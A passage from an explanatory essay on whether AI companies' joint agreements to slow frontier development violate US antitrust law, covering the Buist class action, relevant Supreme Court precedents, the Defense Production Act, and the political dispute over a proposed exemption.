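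Amodei's request for a waiver is also ambiguous. Someone planning to break the law may ask for immunity, but so may a careful person who intends to wait until the law is clear. If courts treated such requests as evidence of guilt, companies would have good reason to stop making them.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just that rivals acted alike. The companies could argue that each decided independently after the Hugging Face attack, and the plaintiffs could answer that firms rarely announce shared intentions on the same day by coincidence.

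The plaintiffs must also show that they were harmed. They sued within a week of the essay, when subscribers could hardly have noticed slower progress. They would have to prove what the companies would have released without the slowdown. If they succeeded, the damages might be large. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month for a service that is worth 5% less to them because of the slowdown. Each loses $1 a month, so together they lose $120 million a year, which the court would triple to $360 million. If the plaintiffs sought a court order instead of damages, showing a threat of future harm could be enough.

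SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. On 27 October the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse, as Koenig (2026) reported for Law360, a legal news service. Whether the dispute goes to arbitration matters a good deal to the plaintiffs, because few people would pursue a claim worth a dollar a month that way.

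The judge denied SpaceXAI's bid to separate itself from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The ruling concerns which companies must defend the case together. The judge has not found that the companies made an agreement, let alone an illegal one.

### What developers can do without an exemption

Each developer can still slow down on its own. The *Buist* plaintiffs accept this, and also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. A company that independently invites an embedded evaluator raises no problem under section 1. That may change if several companies use the same evaluators to make sure that none exceeds a joint limit, because the evaluators would then be policing the agreement the plaintiffs object to.

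Developers can also help write safety standards. They would face less antitrust risk if the standard tested for safety, newcomers had a say in it, and each company decided for itself whether to adopt it. Customers, insurers or governments could then require it. But companies have misused standards before. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let stand a verdict against a maker of steel pipe for electrical wires. The company and others had packed a meeting with their supporters to keep plastic pipe out of a safety code.

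Government encouragement would not make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that officials had known of their scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The signatories of the White House accord therefore can't assume that Trump's signature protects what they agree to at their regular meetings. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

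A law that required every developer to slow down would avoid the competition law problem, since companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. It would also bind developers that refused to join an agreement, and the government could punish violators, as it could under the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising. However, an American law could not by itself restrain developers in China.

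Congress has already given the president a narrower tool, the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet national defence needs. Companies that keep to an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must attend the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is uncertain whether the Act could cover an agreement to develop a technology more slowly, since its usual purpose is to increase production.

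### The argument over an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. AI companies seem to have since asked for more. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

The case for an exemption is that a developer slowing down alone bears most of the burden but achieves only a small part of the possible benefit. If developers can't discuss joint limits without risking triple damages, they may not find out whether their rivals would also prefer to slow down. If they are in a stag hunt, a credible exchange of information could be enough for them to slow down together.

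One argument against such agreements is that the companies could also profit from them. Using less computing power would save them money, and they might be able to charge more for their existing services. People who meet to discuss safety can go on to discuss prices. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the *Buist* plaintiffs, thinks private agreements would make AI more dangerous because they would leave safety to companies that exist to make a profit.

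Developers who set the pace themselves would mainly consider their own profits, so they might go too slowly for buyers or too fast for public safety. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out, so an exemption from competition law would be safer if public officials had to approve the limits. The exemption could also expire after a year or two, exclude discussion of prices, and require the companies to publish what they agreed.

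Critics also fear that established companies would use an exemption to keep newcomers out. That would depend on which companies the limits applied to. If every developer had to pay $50 million for safety tests, a company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.5% of them on the tests, while a start-up with $100 million in sales would spend half. Limits that applied only to the most advanced models would instead help smaller companies catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm behind the frontier adds nothing to the danger, so there would be little reason to restrain it until it got close.

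Tom's Hardware reports that China's state-run newspaper China Daily made a similar complaint, calling the proposed arrangement a club that had written its membership rules before naming the guests. Even with an exemption in American law, American developers that slowed down together would have to consider whether Chinese developers would catch up.

The Trump administration has so far sided with the critics. According to a Law360 headline, it called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competition. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asked why the companies would want regulation that he thinks could bankrupt them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. The administration has instead backed the accord,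 under which each company remains responsible for its own technology and may develop it as fast as it likes.
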